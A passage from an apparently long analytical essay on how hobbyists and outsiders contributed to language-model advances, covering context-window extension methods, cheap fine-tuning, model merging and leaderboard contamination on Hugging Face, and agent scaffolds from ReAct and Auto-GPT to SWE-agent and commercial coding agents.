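So bloc97 was at most two months ahead of Meta, and probably less. Code Llama's developers had to choose the base before they ran the long-context training, evaluated the models and wrote the paper, so they may have chosen it in July, or even before bloc97's post. People outside Meta benefited more clearly, because they could use the method all summer.

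Nobody else is known to have found NTK-by-parts or YaRN's temperature formula at the time, so the lead time for these could be much longer. But they matter less to a large laboratory, which has the compute to train on long texts until the model adapts. They are most valuable to outsiders who want a longer window with a few hundred processor-hours of training or none, so it makes sense that outsiders found them.

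All of this depended on open weights. The methods change a calculation inside the model, which no API let customers do, so an outsider with only API access could not have tested them. bloc97 needed only a copy of the weights and a machine to run them on.

Yet someone could have made the discovery earlier, because two older open models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, also used RoPE. GPT-NeoX had been out since 2022, and anyone could have multiplied its positions by 1/4. Perhaps nobody tried because few people used these models for long conversations, whereas LLaMA was good enough to make a window of 2,048 tokens frustrating. That fits the view that more users bring discoveries sooner, but Meta's researchers began working on the problem at the same time, and they had not needed a leak to get the weights.

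It is less clear that thousands of people were necessary. The known inventions came from a handful of people who read one another's posts. bloc97 built on work by kaiokendev and Meta, and emozilla built on bloc97's. Quesnelle and Shippole had released a model with kaiokendev before they worked on YaRN, and bloc97 was on the YaRN team. These people improved on earlier work more than they searched in parallel, and they progressed quickly because they posted each step within days. kaiokendev also published failed attempts, which saved others from repeating them.

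The rest of the crowd mostly tested settings. In the discussion of jxy's proposal, one user tried ten bases between 57,200 and 120,000 for a window of 16,000 tokens and found that 70,000 worked best on a particular model. Others reported crashes or confirmed that the settings worked on their machines. The program's maintainer delayed adding the feature because new methods were "popping up by the hour". On 18 July, three days after the first version was added, cebtenzzre (2023) started work on NTK-by-parts in *llama*. With advice from bloc97, that work turned into support for YaRN, which was added to the program on 1 November. Such testing brought the methods to users quickly, but a few careful experimenters could have found most of what it produced.

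Nearly everyone in these discussions was also adjusting the same two numbers. Lazer and Friedman's simulations suggest this is risky, because a well-connected group can settle on one decent solution too early. But it isn't clear that this group missed anything better, since many laboratories ended up adjusting the same numbers.

### Long-context models since 2023

Researchers have credited the outsiders. *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (2024) compares the method emozilla posted on Reddit with methods from three papers. *Position Encoding in Transformers*, a 2026 survey, traces NTK-aware scaling to the open-source community.

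Developers have adopted the methods widely too. A survey of how they extend context windows, *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), includes these models:

| Model | Longest context, in tokens | How the developer extended it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 128,000 | Larger base and YaRN |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 128,000 | Larger base, YaRN and a method that splits the text into chunks |
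| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 128,000 | Larger base and YaRN, with some layers that use no position encoding |
| Hunyuan-A13B (Tencent) | 256,000 | NTK-aware scaling |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 16,000 | Larger base |
| MiniMax-01 (MiniMax) | 4 million | Larger base, with a cheaper form of attention in seven of every eight layers |

Using a larger base is the most common method in the survey. It is the same operation as NTK-aware scaling, except that developers often choose the number by experiment instead of using bloc97's formula. Many of them may have got the idea from Code Llama rather than Reddit, so the table can't show how much either source influenced them.

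These methods have largely replaced plain interpolation, and models now get much of their ability to handle long contexts from training on long texts. Developers typically pretrain a model on short sequences, raise the base, and continue on longer ones. Xiong and colleagues found that this used about 40% less compute than training on long sequences from the start, with almost no loss of quality. They also found that the quality of the additional data mattered more than the number of long documents in it. Amateurs could contribute little at this stage, since even the study's small comparison runs used 80 billion tokens each.

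People still use methods that extend the context window without further training, because they want to go beyond the length a developer trained for. *Jet-Long*, from July 2026, calls these methods the dominant way of deploying open-weight models on long texts. It proposes a new one that leaves nearby positions unchanged and compresses distant ones by a factor that grows with the text's length. Like the method emozilla posted in 2023, it does not change how the model behaves on short inputs.

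## Fine-tuned and merged models on Hugging Face

The people who extended LLaMA's context window posted their methods on Reddit and GitHub. They put many of the resulting models on Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model for others to download. *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing where models come from, puts the number of models on the site at 2.9 million in July 2026. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reported that people were adding more than 100,000 a month. If discoveries are roughly proportional to attempts, a collection this large should contain a great many discoveries.

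### Cheap fine-tuning

Hobbyists did not invent the two methods that let so many of them fine-tune large models. The first was LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which kaiokendev used on LLaMA. Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published it in 2021. What it adds to each of the model's weight matrices, W, is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + B × A

A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. People can share the addition as a small file, called an adapter, without the rest of the model.

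The computer still has to hold the whole model in memory during training. QLoRA, which Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington published in May 2023, reduces the memory needed by storing the original weights with 4 bits each instead of 16, a technique called quantization. Fine-tuning the largest LLaMA model in the ordinary way took more than 780 gigabytes of memory, but QLoRA did it on one processor with 48 gigabytes. This made each attempt at fine-tuning cheaper, which in Scherer's dart analogy makes many more attempts worthwhile.

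### Families of models

People who upload a model can state which existing model it came from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these statements to draw family trees from the records of 1.86 million models. One of the smaller trees starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and has 147 members. Granite has 18 children, 13 of them quantized copies and five fine-tuned models. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own.

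People do build on one another's models, but most fine-tuned models have no recorded descendants. The data contain about 191,000 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent, 41,000 chains of three generations and 11,000 of four. A few family trees are almost 40 generations deep.

Derived models tend to differ from their parents in the same ways. The licence changed in 15% of cases, usually from a company's restrictive licence to a permissive one, even where the parent's terms may have forbidden the change. The stated task changed in 23% of cases. Lists of supported languages shrank, often to English alone. The model card, the page that documents a model, was about half as long as the parent's, and roughly 30% of derived models' cards contained a phrase such as "automatically generated".

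These shared changes explain the study's oddest result, that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite, because each child would differ from the parent by one set of changes and from its sibling by two. Suppose instead that the parent supports twelve languages and has a company licence and a long model card. Two developers, working separately, fine-tune it for English conversation, choose a permissive licence and publish whatever card their training software writes. Both children now differ from the parent in language, licence and model card, but match each other in all three.

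This is weak evidence of duplication on a huge scale. Laufer and colleagues compared the words in the models' descriptions, not their weights, and two different experiments can have similar descriptions if both people used the same software. The descriptions can also include a tag naming the parent model, which siblings share and the parent lacks.

People's choice of base model is easier to measure, and it has become much less varied. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, found that Alibaba's Qwen models were the base for 1% of new derived models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. The coverage formula shows that such crowding leaves more approaches untried, although people can do very different things with the same base. But a common base also lets people compare their results and even combine their models.

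### Who gets the downloads

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) obtained Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day, which left 2.2 billion. For the most popular models, which account for about half of these downloads, they hired people to record details such as the training methods and any models each was derived from. Companies' share of downloads of these models fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025. Unaffiliated users' share rose from 17% to 39%, while universities' share stayed at about 9%.

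The records also show how much of the demand was for some kinds of derived model:

| How someone made the model | Share of downloads, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantization | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| LoRA and other cheap fine-tuning | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Merging with another model | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

A model can appear in more than one row, and the table leaves out ordinary fine-tuning. The growth is mostly in quantization. Among models created in the year to August 2025, more than 22% of downloads went to a few organisations, such as lmstudio-community, that repackage other people's models to run more efficiently or in a particular program.

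Outsiders have therefore become very important in distributing models, but distributing a model is different from discovering something new. One of the most downloaded repositories from an unaffiliated user, yolo-world-mirror, has 2.4% of all downloads, and its name suggests that it is a copy of somebody else's model. A new training method downloaded by only 20 researchers could matter more for capabilities.

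### New techniques, conversions and near-copies

Nobody has measured what share of uploads contain a new technique. Format conversions are the easiest uploads to recognise. People who run models at home usually want a quantized version in a format such as GGUF, which llama.cpp can read, and volunteers often make one soon after a release.

Several volunteers often convert the same model. In *EvoCache*, Wang and Buyya (2026) examined the 1,000 most downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026 and found that 61 of the 100 most popular language models were available from at least two publishers. They also found 738 cases in which different publishers had quantized the same model to the same setting. In 724 of these, the publishers had no identical files.

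The differences were often small. Some publishers run sample text through a model to find which weights most need accurate storage, and they choose different samples. In pairs of files that differed mainly because of these choices, 81% of the bytes that Wang and Buyya could compare were typically the same. Some of these publishers may have been testing a better way to quantize, but most of the work was probably duplication.

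Counting quantized conversions takes some guesswork because Hugging Face has no single field that identifies them. *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched model names and tags for terms like "gguf" and "4bit", and had to exclude words like "unquantized". Lambert and Brand leave GGUF uploads out of their count of derived models because these would inflate it.

Fine-tuned models are harder to classify. Fewer than 30% of all models name a parent, according to Horwitz and colleagues. Laufer and colleagues found a model card for 67% of models, whereas Horwitz and colleagues reported that more than 60% had none.

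Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied about 317,000 language models and found that more than half lacked a licence or a statement of how their makers had derived them. They trained a classifier to fill in the missing information from each model's configuration file, which lists the settings a program needs to load it. This raised the number of family lines they could trace from about 32,000 to 132,000. It also showed that people fine-tune models much more often than they report doing so.

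Uploaders can also be wrong about what they have made. In *Spanner*, Ritch (2026) compared models' weights directly and found several models whose stated parent may be wrong. According to *modelDNA*, the developer of Reflection-70B promoted it in September 2024 as a breakthrough in fine-tuning, but other users compared its weights with those of known models and found that the claims didn't hold up.

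Yet none of these methods can recognise a new technique. Someone who invented a training algorithm could have the same configuration file as someone running a standard script for the tenth time. Comparing weights doesn't solve the problem either. When Ritch followed a model through its training, the squared distance between its weights at a given point and its final weights depended almost entirely on how much training remained and how large the steps were. Distance between weights therefore mainly shows how much someone has trained a model.

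Benchmark scores are more informative, because a useful discovery should make a model better than its relatives. Horwitz and colleagues studied 17,500 models descended from Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. About 300 had a score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. They predicted a model's score from its five nearest scored relatives with an average error of 3.1 points, compared with 8.5 for a simple baseline that ignored the family tree. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) also predicted scores better by using family relationships, in a study of 2,934 models and six benchmarks.

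So most descendants score about as well as their close relatives. This pattern would appear if few of them contained a real improvement, but also if a technique improved a whole branch of the family. The share of uploads with a new technique is probably tiny, but even 0.1% of 2.9 million would be 2,900 techniques.

### Partial releases on LocalLLaMA

People's conversations sometimes show what they learned from one another, which a family tree of models doesn't. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied LocalLLaMA, the Reddit forum where bloc97 had posted NTK-aware scaling. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used a program to sort them by topic, and read a small sample closely. The paper gives the sample as 134 posts in one place and 124 in another.

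They describe a cycle that begins when someone releases something useful but incomplete. Others point out what is missing, and some of them supply it. For example, one member shared WizardVicunaLM, a fine-tuned model made with a new training method, but lacked the resources to train larger versions. Commenters asked for other sizes, and several members then donated computing power, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, and published quantized copies.

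New versions of llama.cpp often stopped working with older model files, which frustrated people who had working setups. In response, an experienced member made a separate version of the program, KoboldCpp, to keep it stable. The same complaints led users to support GGUF as a standard format.

New versions of WizardVicunaLM helped show whether its method worked at other model sizes, which its creator couldn't afford to test. KoboldCpp let people spend less time on repairs, though it didn't add a capability to any model.

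Forum members spend much of their effort fixing bugs, making quantized files, keeping programs compatible with one another and building missing benchmarks. Lee and colleagues argue that much of this work makes up for what developers left out of their releases. They think members could spend more time on new ideas if developers made sure that new models worked with popular programs on the day of release.

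The study doesn't measure how members divide their time. It also sampled the most discussed posts, where experiments that got no replies were unlikely to appear, so it probably overstates how often criticism leads to an improvement. Still, the results are a reason not to treat every member as a searcher, since people in the sample typically wrote only one comment and some of the most active members were doing maintenance. But a person who maintains a good program may contribute more to discovery than another experimenter would, because thousands of others can run trials with it.

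### How merging works

Merging is the technique most closely associated with hobbyists on Hugging Face. It combines existing models by arithmetic on their weights, with no training. For models fine-tuned from the same base, the usual formula is

merged weights = base + λ₁ × (model 1 − base) + λ₂ × (model 2 − base) + …

where each λ sets how strongly one model's changes count. Suppose a certain weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.60 in a version fine-tuned for maths and 0.46 in a version fine-tuned for Japanese. With both λs at 0.5, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.53. The program repeats this for every weight in the model. If the λs add up to 1, the base cancels out and the result is a weighted average of the fine-tuned models.

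Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually produces nonsense, because they store similar functions in different places. Fine-tuning changes a model only slightly, so, as Horwitz and colleagues explain, the fine-tuned model keeps its internal parts in mostly the same order as the original. Averaging the weights of two models related in this way often produces a working model.

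Academic and company researchers published the main ideas in 2022. In March, Wortsman and colleagues, from institutions including the University of Washington, Google and Meta, published *Model soups*. They fine-tuned an image model many times with different settings. The normal practice was to keep only the best version, but they averaged several of the good ones. The resulting model was more accurate than the best single version and set a record of 90.94% on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. In December, Ilharco and colleagues published *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, which introduced the formula with differences from the base. Adding several differences gave one model several skills, and subtracting one weakened a skill.

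Hobbyists using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, were doing similar arithmetic at about the same time. AUTOMATIC1111, a popular free program for running it, let users average two models or add the difference between two models to a third. Merging is therefore probably another case of multiple discovery, although averaging is such a simple idea that neither group can claim to have been far ahead of the other.

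### Merge kits, stacked layers and automated search

In 2023 the programmer Charles Goddard released mergekit, a free program for merging language models. The user lists the models and the values of λ in a short file, and an ordinary computer can then merge them without a graphics processor. Mergekit also included newer methods from academic papers. TIES, for example, drops the smallest weight changes and resolves conflicts where the models' changes to a weight have opposite signs. DARE drops most of the changes at random and enlarges the rest.

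Because merges were so easy to try, people made thousands of them, then merged the results. By early 2024 merged models were prominent near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking, especially among small models. Horwitz and colleagues found that merging was about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models on the site. Merged language models also had 30% more influence than their unmerged siblings, measured by the downloads of their descendants. People may have picked the most promising models to merge, so this doesn't show that merging made them better.

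Some hobbyists rearranged whole layers instead of averaging weights. In late 2023 a developer known as Alpindale made Goliath 120B by interleaving blocks of layers from two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, each with 70 billion weights. Such a model can write coherent text, which is surprising because each layer was trained to work with the output of a particular neighbour. It works partly because a layer mostly makes small additions to the representation it passes on, so a layer in a slightly unusual position still receives something it can use.

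The South Korean company Upstage published a more careful version of this in December 2023. It took two copies of a 32-layer model, removed the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, and joined them into a 48-layer model. Then it continued pretraining to repair the join. Researchers had been stacking copies of trained layers to speed up pretraining since at least 2019, before hobbyists began reusing layers, but the hobbyists found that a stacked model could be usable without any more training.

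In 2024 David Noel Ng, an independent tinkerer, reached the top of the leaderboard with a model of 72 billion weights in which he had repeated a block of seven middle layers without changing any weights. Ng later wrote that he had searched for the best block using two small tests outside the leaderboard, which makes it less likely that he had simply fitted the model to the leaderboard's questions. His method resembles recurrent depth, the technique in OpenAI's Astra model, since both run part of a network more than once. But nothing shows that OpenAI got the idea from hobbyists, and academics had built networks with repeated layers years earlier.

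Choosing which models to merge, and in what proportions, was mostly trial and error. Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, automated it in March 2024. Their program starts with many random recipes, tests the resulting models, and makes new recipes by varying the best ones. They used it to merge a Japanese model with two models fine-tuned for maths, then tested the result on 250 maths problems in Japanese:

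| Model, each with 7 billion weights | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| Japanese model | 9.6% |
| First maths model | 18.4% |
| Second maths model | 30.0% |
| Merged model | 52.0% |

The merged model was much better than any of its parents at a task that needed both skills. Akiba and colleagues had chosen the recipe using different problems, and a 22-point gap on 250 questions is far too large to be luck. This is good evidence that merging can produce a useful ability that none of the parents had to the same degree. It also shows that one company's search program could replace a lot of uncoordinated tinkering, because the program keeps a record of every recipe it has tried.

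### Were the leaderboard gains real?

The Open LLM Leaderboard attracted many of the people who merged models because anyone could submit a model for Hugging Face to test. But the test questions were public, and some had ended up in training data.

UltraFeedback, a popular fine-tuning dataset, for example, includes prompts from several sources, one of which was TruthfulQA, a leaderboard benchmark. Developers could train on UltraFeedback in good faith and raise their score partly because the model had seen the questions. This may also partly explain why related Mistral models had such similar TruthfulQA scores.

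Merging made contamination worse. People often picked the highest-scoring models as parents, and contaminated models were more likely to score highly. The merged model could inherit some of what its parents had memorised, score well, and become a parent itself. Someone could spread contamination this way without training a model or looking at a dataset.

Searching training data for copied text doesn't always reveal that a model was trained on test questions. In 2023, researchers at LMSYS trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on reworded test questions. It matched GPT-4's scores on several benchmarks, and the usual search for overlapping strings of words didn't detect the reworded questions.

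Even with clean data, the top of a crowded leaderboard is partly luck. GSM8K, another of the benchmarks, has 1,319 test problems. If a model would solve 70% of such problems in the long run, its score on the test has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If 1,000 equally good models took the test and their errors were independent, the best score would be about four points too high on average. Models from one family make similar mistakes, and if their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the excess would be only 1.3 points. Averaging several benchmarks reduces it further, but people were often competing over fractions of a point.

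Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's benchmarks with harder ones in June 2024. In its announcement, it said that scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA no longer reflected general ability because some fine-tuning datasets contained those tests. It closed the leaderboard in March 2025.

Controlled comparisons have since confirmed that merging can improve models, but they have not confirmed most of the recipes. In *A Systematic Study of Model Merging Techniques in Large Language Models* (2025), Hitit, Girrbach and Akata tested six methods on models that other people had fine-tuned. Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest, reliably improved performance. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), Yadav and colleagues merged models with up to 64 billion weights and found that merging worked better with larger models and that the choice of method made little difference at larger sizes.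 Much of hobbyists' effort to compare recipes on the leaderboard therefore probably produced nothing that lasted.

### Merging in the laboratories

Companies that train large models now merge them too. Meta reported in 2024 that it averaged models from different training runs at each stage of fine-tuning Llama 3, and Google did something similar for Gemma 2. These companies run private tests and have little reason to keep a method that helps only on public test questions, so their use of merging is further evidence that the gain is real.

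Cohere relied on merging more heavily for Command A, a model with 111 billion weights that it released in March 2025. Separate teams within the company trained expert versions for areas such as code, maths and multilingual text, which were then merged into one model. Merging let each team work on its own data without waiting for the others or damaging their results.

Hobbyists probably did little or nothing to help these laboratories learn the basic method sooner. Researchers at Google and Meta helped write *Model soups* more than a year before mergekit appeared, and any laboratory could have read it. Laboratories could also merge their own models without waiting for the open weights that outsiders needed. Hobbyists produced early evidence that merging worked on many different language models, which may have encouraged companies to try it sooner, though how much sooner is a guess.

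Independent tinkerers may have a longer lead in stacking and repeating layers without further training, because no large laboratory is known to have published this method first. But developers who want a deeper model can usually afford to train one, so the finding was most useful to those who couldn't.

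## Agent programs, from ReAct to coding agents

Merging changes a model's weights, so it requires a copy of them. An agent program only controls what happens between calls to the model, so most people who built the early ones needed only API access.

The program works in a loop. Suppose a user wants to fix a bug. The program sends the model a description of the bug and a list of available actions, such as running a command. The model replies with an action, perhaps a command that runs the project's tests. The program carries it out, adds the output to the prompt, and calls the model again. The prompt now includes the name of the failed test, so the model can reply with a command to open the relevant file. This continues until the model signals that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit on steps or cost. The model only writes text, and ordinary software, which developers call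 a scaffold or a harness, does the rest.

### MRKL and ReAct

In May 2022, AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that trains language models, published an early design for connecting a model to tools. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) described a router that sends each question to whichever module suits it, such as a calculator, a database or the language model itself. As an example, the team trained a model with 7 billion weights to pick out the numbers and the operation from an arithmetic question and pass them to a calculator. After training on one-digit numbers only, the system added nine-digit numbers without error, whereas GPT-3 alone got 80% of three-digit additions right and 9% of five-digit ones. The router was the weak point, handling only 16% of questions with numbers written as words when its training questions had numbers written as digits.

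Five months later, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had the model write a short thought before some or all of its actions, combining chain-of-thought prompting with tool use. The method used a few worked examples in the prompt, each a record of thoughts, actions and results, and required no training. One test was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, where a typical goal is to examine a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. A useful thought there is that lamps are usually on desks. With the best of six prompts, the model completed 71% of the games, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, thoughts raised the share of correct purchases from 30% to 40%, while expert humans reached 60%. Thoughts helped much less on questions that required looking things up on Wikipedia, and on one of those benchmarks ReAct scored slightly lower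 than chain-of-thought prompting without tools.

Shunyu Yao, a Princeton student, worked on ReAct as an intern at Google, so it was partly a laboratory's discovery. The main experiments used the largest PaLM model, which outsiders couldn't access. But GPT-3 did even better in an additional test, so someone with an API account could have made the same discovery.

The loop also predated ReAct. OpenAI had trained a model to browse the web in 2021, and Yao and colleagues credit Inner Monologue, a Google robotics project from earlier in 2022, as the first to feed the results of a language model's actions back to it in this way. Several groups were working on the problem within a year, so ReAct's lead was probably a matter of months.

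*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) challenged the explanation that ReAct's gains came from mixing thoughts with actions. It varied the worked examples in the prompt and found that the gains on tasks such as ALFWorld came instead from how closely the examples resembled the task. Changes as small as using synonyms in the examples could hurt performance. Later programs kept ReAct's loop but dropped most of the examples.

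### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

In October 2022 Harrison Chase, who worked at a start-up, released LangChain, a free library for building programs around language models. It soon included ready-made versions of MRKL and ReAct, so a hobbyist could set up an agent in a few lines of code.

A burst of projects followed OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Within about three weeks, the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima had published BabyAGI and the game developer Toran Bruce Richards had published Auto-GPT. BabyAGI keeps a to-do list. It uses separate prompts to have the model carry out the first task, add new tasks based on the result, and put the list in order. Auto-GPT takes a goal from the user and has the model write out its reasoning, a plan and a criticism of that plan before each action. It can also search the web and save notes. Both programs used OpenAI's API.

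More than 100,000 people starred Auto-GPT on GitHub within weeks, but few measured how well it worked. Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, ran it on 50 WebShop purchases and 134 ALFWorld games, changing only the model inside:

| Model | WebShop | ALFWorld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| Vicuna | 0% | 0% |
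| Small models trained for the task, without Auto-GPT | 22.7% | 30.6% |

Auto-GPT was of little use without GPT-4. Vicuna, a model outsiders had fine-tuned from LLaMA, failed because it couldn't write replies in the format the program required. As with step-by-step prompting in 2020, tinkerers got more from API access to the best closed model than from the weights of a weaker one.

Even with GPT-4, Auto-GPT did worse than ReAct with PaLM, which completed 57% of the same ALFWorld games on average and made 40% of the WebShop purchases correctly. The comparison is unfair because Yao and colleagues showed the model complete solutions to similar tasks, whereas Auto-GPT's prompts only demonstrated the tools. Still, the results give no sign that Auto-GPT's plans, criticism and long-term memory improved on ReAct's simpler loop.

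Mistakes add up quickly in a program that runs without supervision. By the formula Gwern applied to chains of thought, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time, and one that is right 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time. Yao and colleagues read 50 of ReAct's failures on Wikipedia questions and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, including cases in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action. *AutoGen* (2023), which introduced a competing program, reports difficulty getting Auto-GPT to follow the instructions for a set of browser tasks, and attributes this to Auto-GPT's limited extensibility.

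Some features of these projects appear in later products. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, both tell the model to keep a to-do list for long tasks, and Claude Code can hand parts of a task to other copies of the model. But a to-do list is an obvious idea, and the laboratories probably didn't need BabyAGI to think of it. OpenAI had announced plugins, which let ChatGPT call outside services, a week before Auto-GPT appeared. The timing suggests that GPT-4 prompted this activity by making such programs just good enough to be interesting. The thousands of people who then tried them mostly found the same failures.

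### SWE-agent and its interface

A year later, a small group at Princeton made a more lasting contribution by measuring which parts of the program helped. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued in *SWE-agent* that a language model needs different tools from a human programmer. Two members of the group, Yao and Karthik Narasimhan, had worked on ReAct, and a third, Ofir Press, had given the talk where kaiokendev got the idea behind position interpolation.

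Their test was SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub, which the same group had helped to create. A solution counts if the project's own tests pass. In the simplest version, GPT-4 Turbo worked through an ordinary command line. It wasted many steps moving between folders, and got no warning when an edit broke the code. SWE-agent added a handful of commands designed for the model:

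- A search lists at most 50 matches and otherwise asks for a narrower query.
- The file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, with line numbers.
- The edit command checks the syntax and rejects changes that would introduce an error.
- The program shortens all but the last five results to one line each, so that old output doesn't fill the prompt.

On a subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% with the command line and 18% with SWE-agent. Since the model was the same, the difference came from the program.

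Yang and colleagues also changed one part at a time. The score fell from 18% to 10.3% without the edit command, to 12.7% when the agent was shown whole files, and to 15.7% without a special search tool. A search tool modelled on those in human programmers' editors, which shows one match after another, gave 12%. With that tool, the agent would go through every match until it had used up its budget. The smaller differences may be luck, since 18% and 15.7% are only seven tasks apart, but the larger ones are convincing.

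All of this needed only API access and enough money for thousands of runs at up to $4 each. Others built similar agents at about the same time. Cognition, a start-up, announced its coding agent Devin in March 2024, three weeks before the Princeton group released SWE-agent's code, and reported a similar score on part of SWE-bench. Researchers in Singapore published AutoCodeRover, which searches code by its structure, in April. The field would therefore have had capable coding agents in the spring of 2024 without SWE-agent. A public explanation of why they worked might have come later, because Cognition kept its program private.

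A loop was not essential. *SWE-MILE* (2026), a later paper on training such agents, describes Agentless, a program that follows a fixed sequence of steps to find the faulty code, repair it and check the repair. Agentless performed about as well as the agents of its time.

### Simpler programs and stronger models

In 2025 the SWE-agent group removed almost everything it had added. Its new program, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. The agent itself is about 100 lines of code, according to the documentation of *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4, it solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 tasks. Anthropic had reported about 70% with its own unpublished program. Google's Gemini 3 Pro later reached 74% with mini-SWE-agent. SWE-bench now uses the program to compare models on equal terms, and describes it as "just a simple ReAct agent loop".

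Models released in 2025 therefore had little trouble with the command line that GPT-4 Turbo had used when it scored 11%. The two subsets differ in difficulty, so the scores don't measure the improvement exactly, but most of it must have come from the models. Developers had started to train them for this kind of work. In June 2023 OpenAI released versions of its models fine-tuned to request a tool in a fixed format, which addressed the kind of failure that had ruined Vicuna's runs. By 2025 developers were training models on whole programming tasks.

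Yao and colleagues had already found in an early experiment that such training could greatly improve results. When they prompted the smaller PaLM models, with 8 and 62 billion weights, to answer Wikipedia questions, ReAct did worse than every other prompt they tried. After they fine-tuned the models on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct became the best method, and the fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights beat every prompted version of the one with 62 billion. The loop had not changed, so in this case the improvement came from the training.

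SWE-agent's advantage over a bare command line, which was seven percentage points in 2024, has also shrunk. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.4 in six agent programs on 112 long projects, such as university programming assignments and sequences of changes to real software. The model completed six projects in SWE-agent and five in mini-SWE-agent, which gives it only a command line.

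Yet the program mattered a great deal in that study. The same model completed 15 projects in Codex, 14 in Claude Code and 12 in GitHub Copilot. Each project has many interdependent parts, and the companies' programs produced plans that captured more of these dependencies. The model mattered even more. In Claude Code, completed projects ranged from three with a fast version of xAI's Grok 4.1 to 19 with Anthropic's Opus 4.7. These numbers are small, but the share of individual tests that the code passed shows the same pattern.

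Other comparisons found little benefit from the companies' programs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model can complete it half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two products with METR's own general-purpose programs. A researcher resampled the results to allow for chance. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in a plain ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5%. The difference was not statistically significant for either model. Both products are designed for a user who checks in from time to time, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply.

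A much larger effect appeared on CORE-Bench, which asks an agent to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the team that runs the benchmark, reports that Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's own program and 78% in Claude Code. Correcting grading errors then raised the Claude Code score to 95%. Opus 4.1, an earlier model, had scored almost ten points lower in Claude Code than in the team's program. The team suggests that Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or that the detailed instructions that helped weaker models may hold back stronger ones.

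If the first explanation is right, outsiders are at a growing disadvantage, because only someone who trains the model can fit it to a particular program. But a newer test points the other way. *RIFT* (2026) has agents write code that turns a photograph of a room into a physics simulation with doors and drawers that open. It varies both the model and the program, and scores the results out of 100:

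| Model | In its developer's own program | In Claude Code | In mini-SWE-agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 56.1 | 56.1 | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 39.7 | 43.8 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22.6 | 27.9 | 25.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash (Z.ai) | 20.2 | 18.0 | 22.4 |

All three models that ran in several programs scored higher in mini-SWE-agent than in their own developer's program. Switching programs changed a model's score by at most about five points, compared with 38 points for switching models within Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 36.4 to 48.9 depending on how long it was set to reason, which is also a larger difference than the program made.

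These results are compatible if the value of a program depends on what the model can't yet do by itself. GPT-4 Turbo needed help editing files. GPT-5.4 could edit files without help but needed it to keep track of a project with dozens of parts. Very small models still need help with the basics. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested five programs on models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion weights. In one run, the smallest model tried 274 times to list the contents of a folder, using the same faulty command all but once, until the error messages filled its context window. A program that interrupted the repetition and cleared the prompt rescued the run. A gain with one of the larger models disappeared when the experimenters collected the data again.

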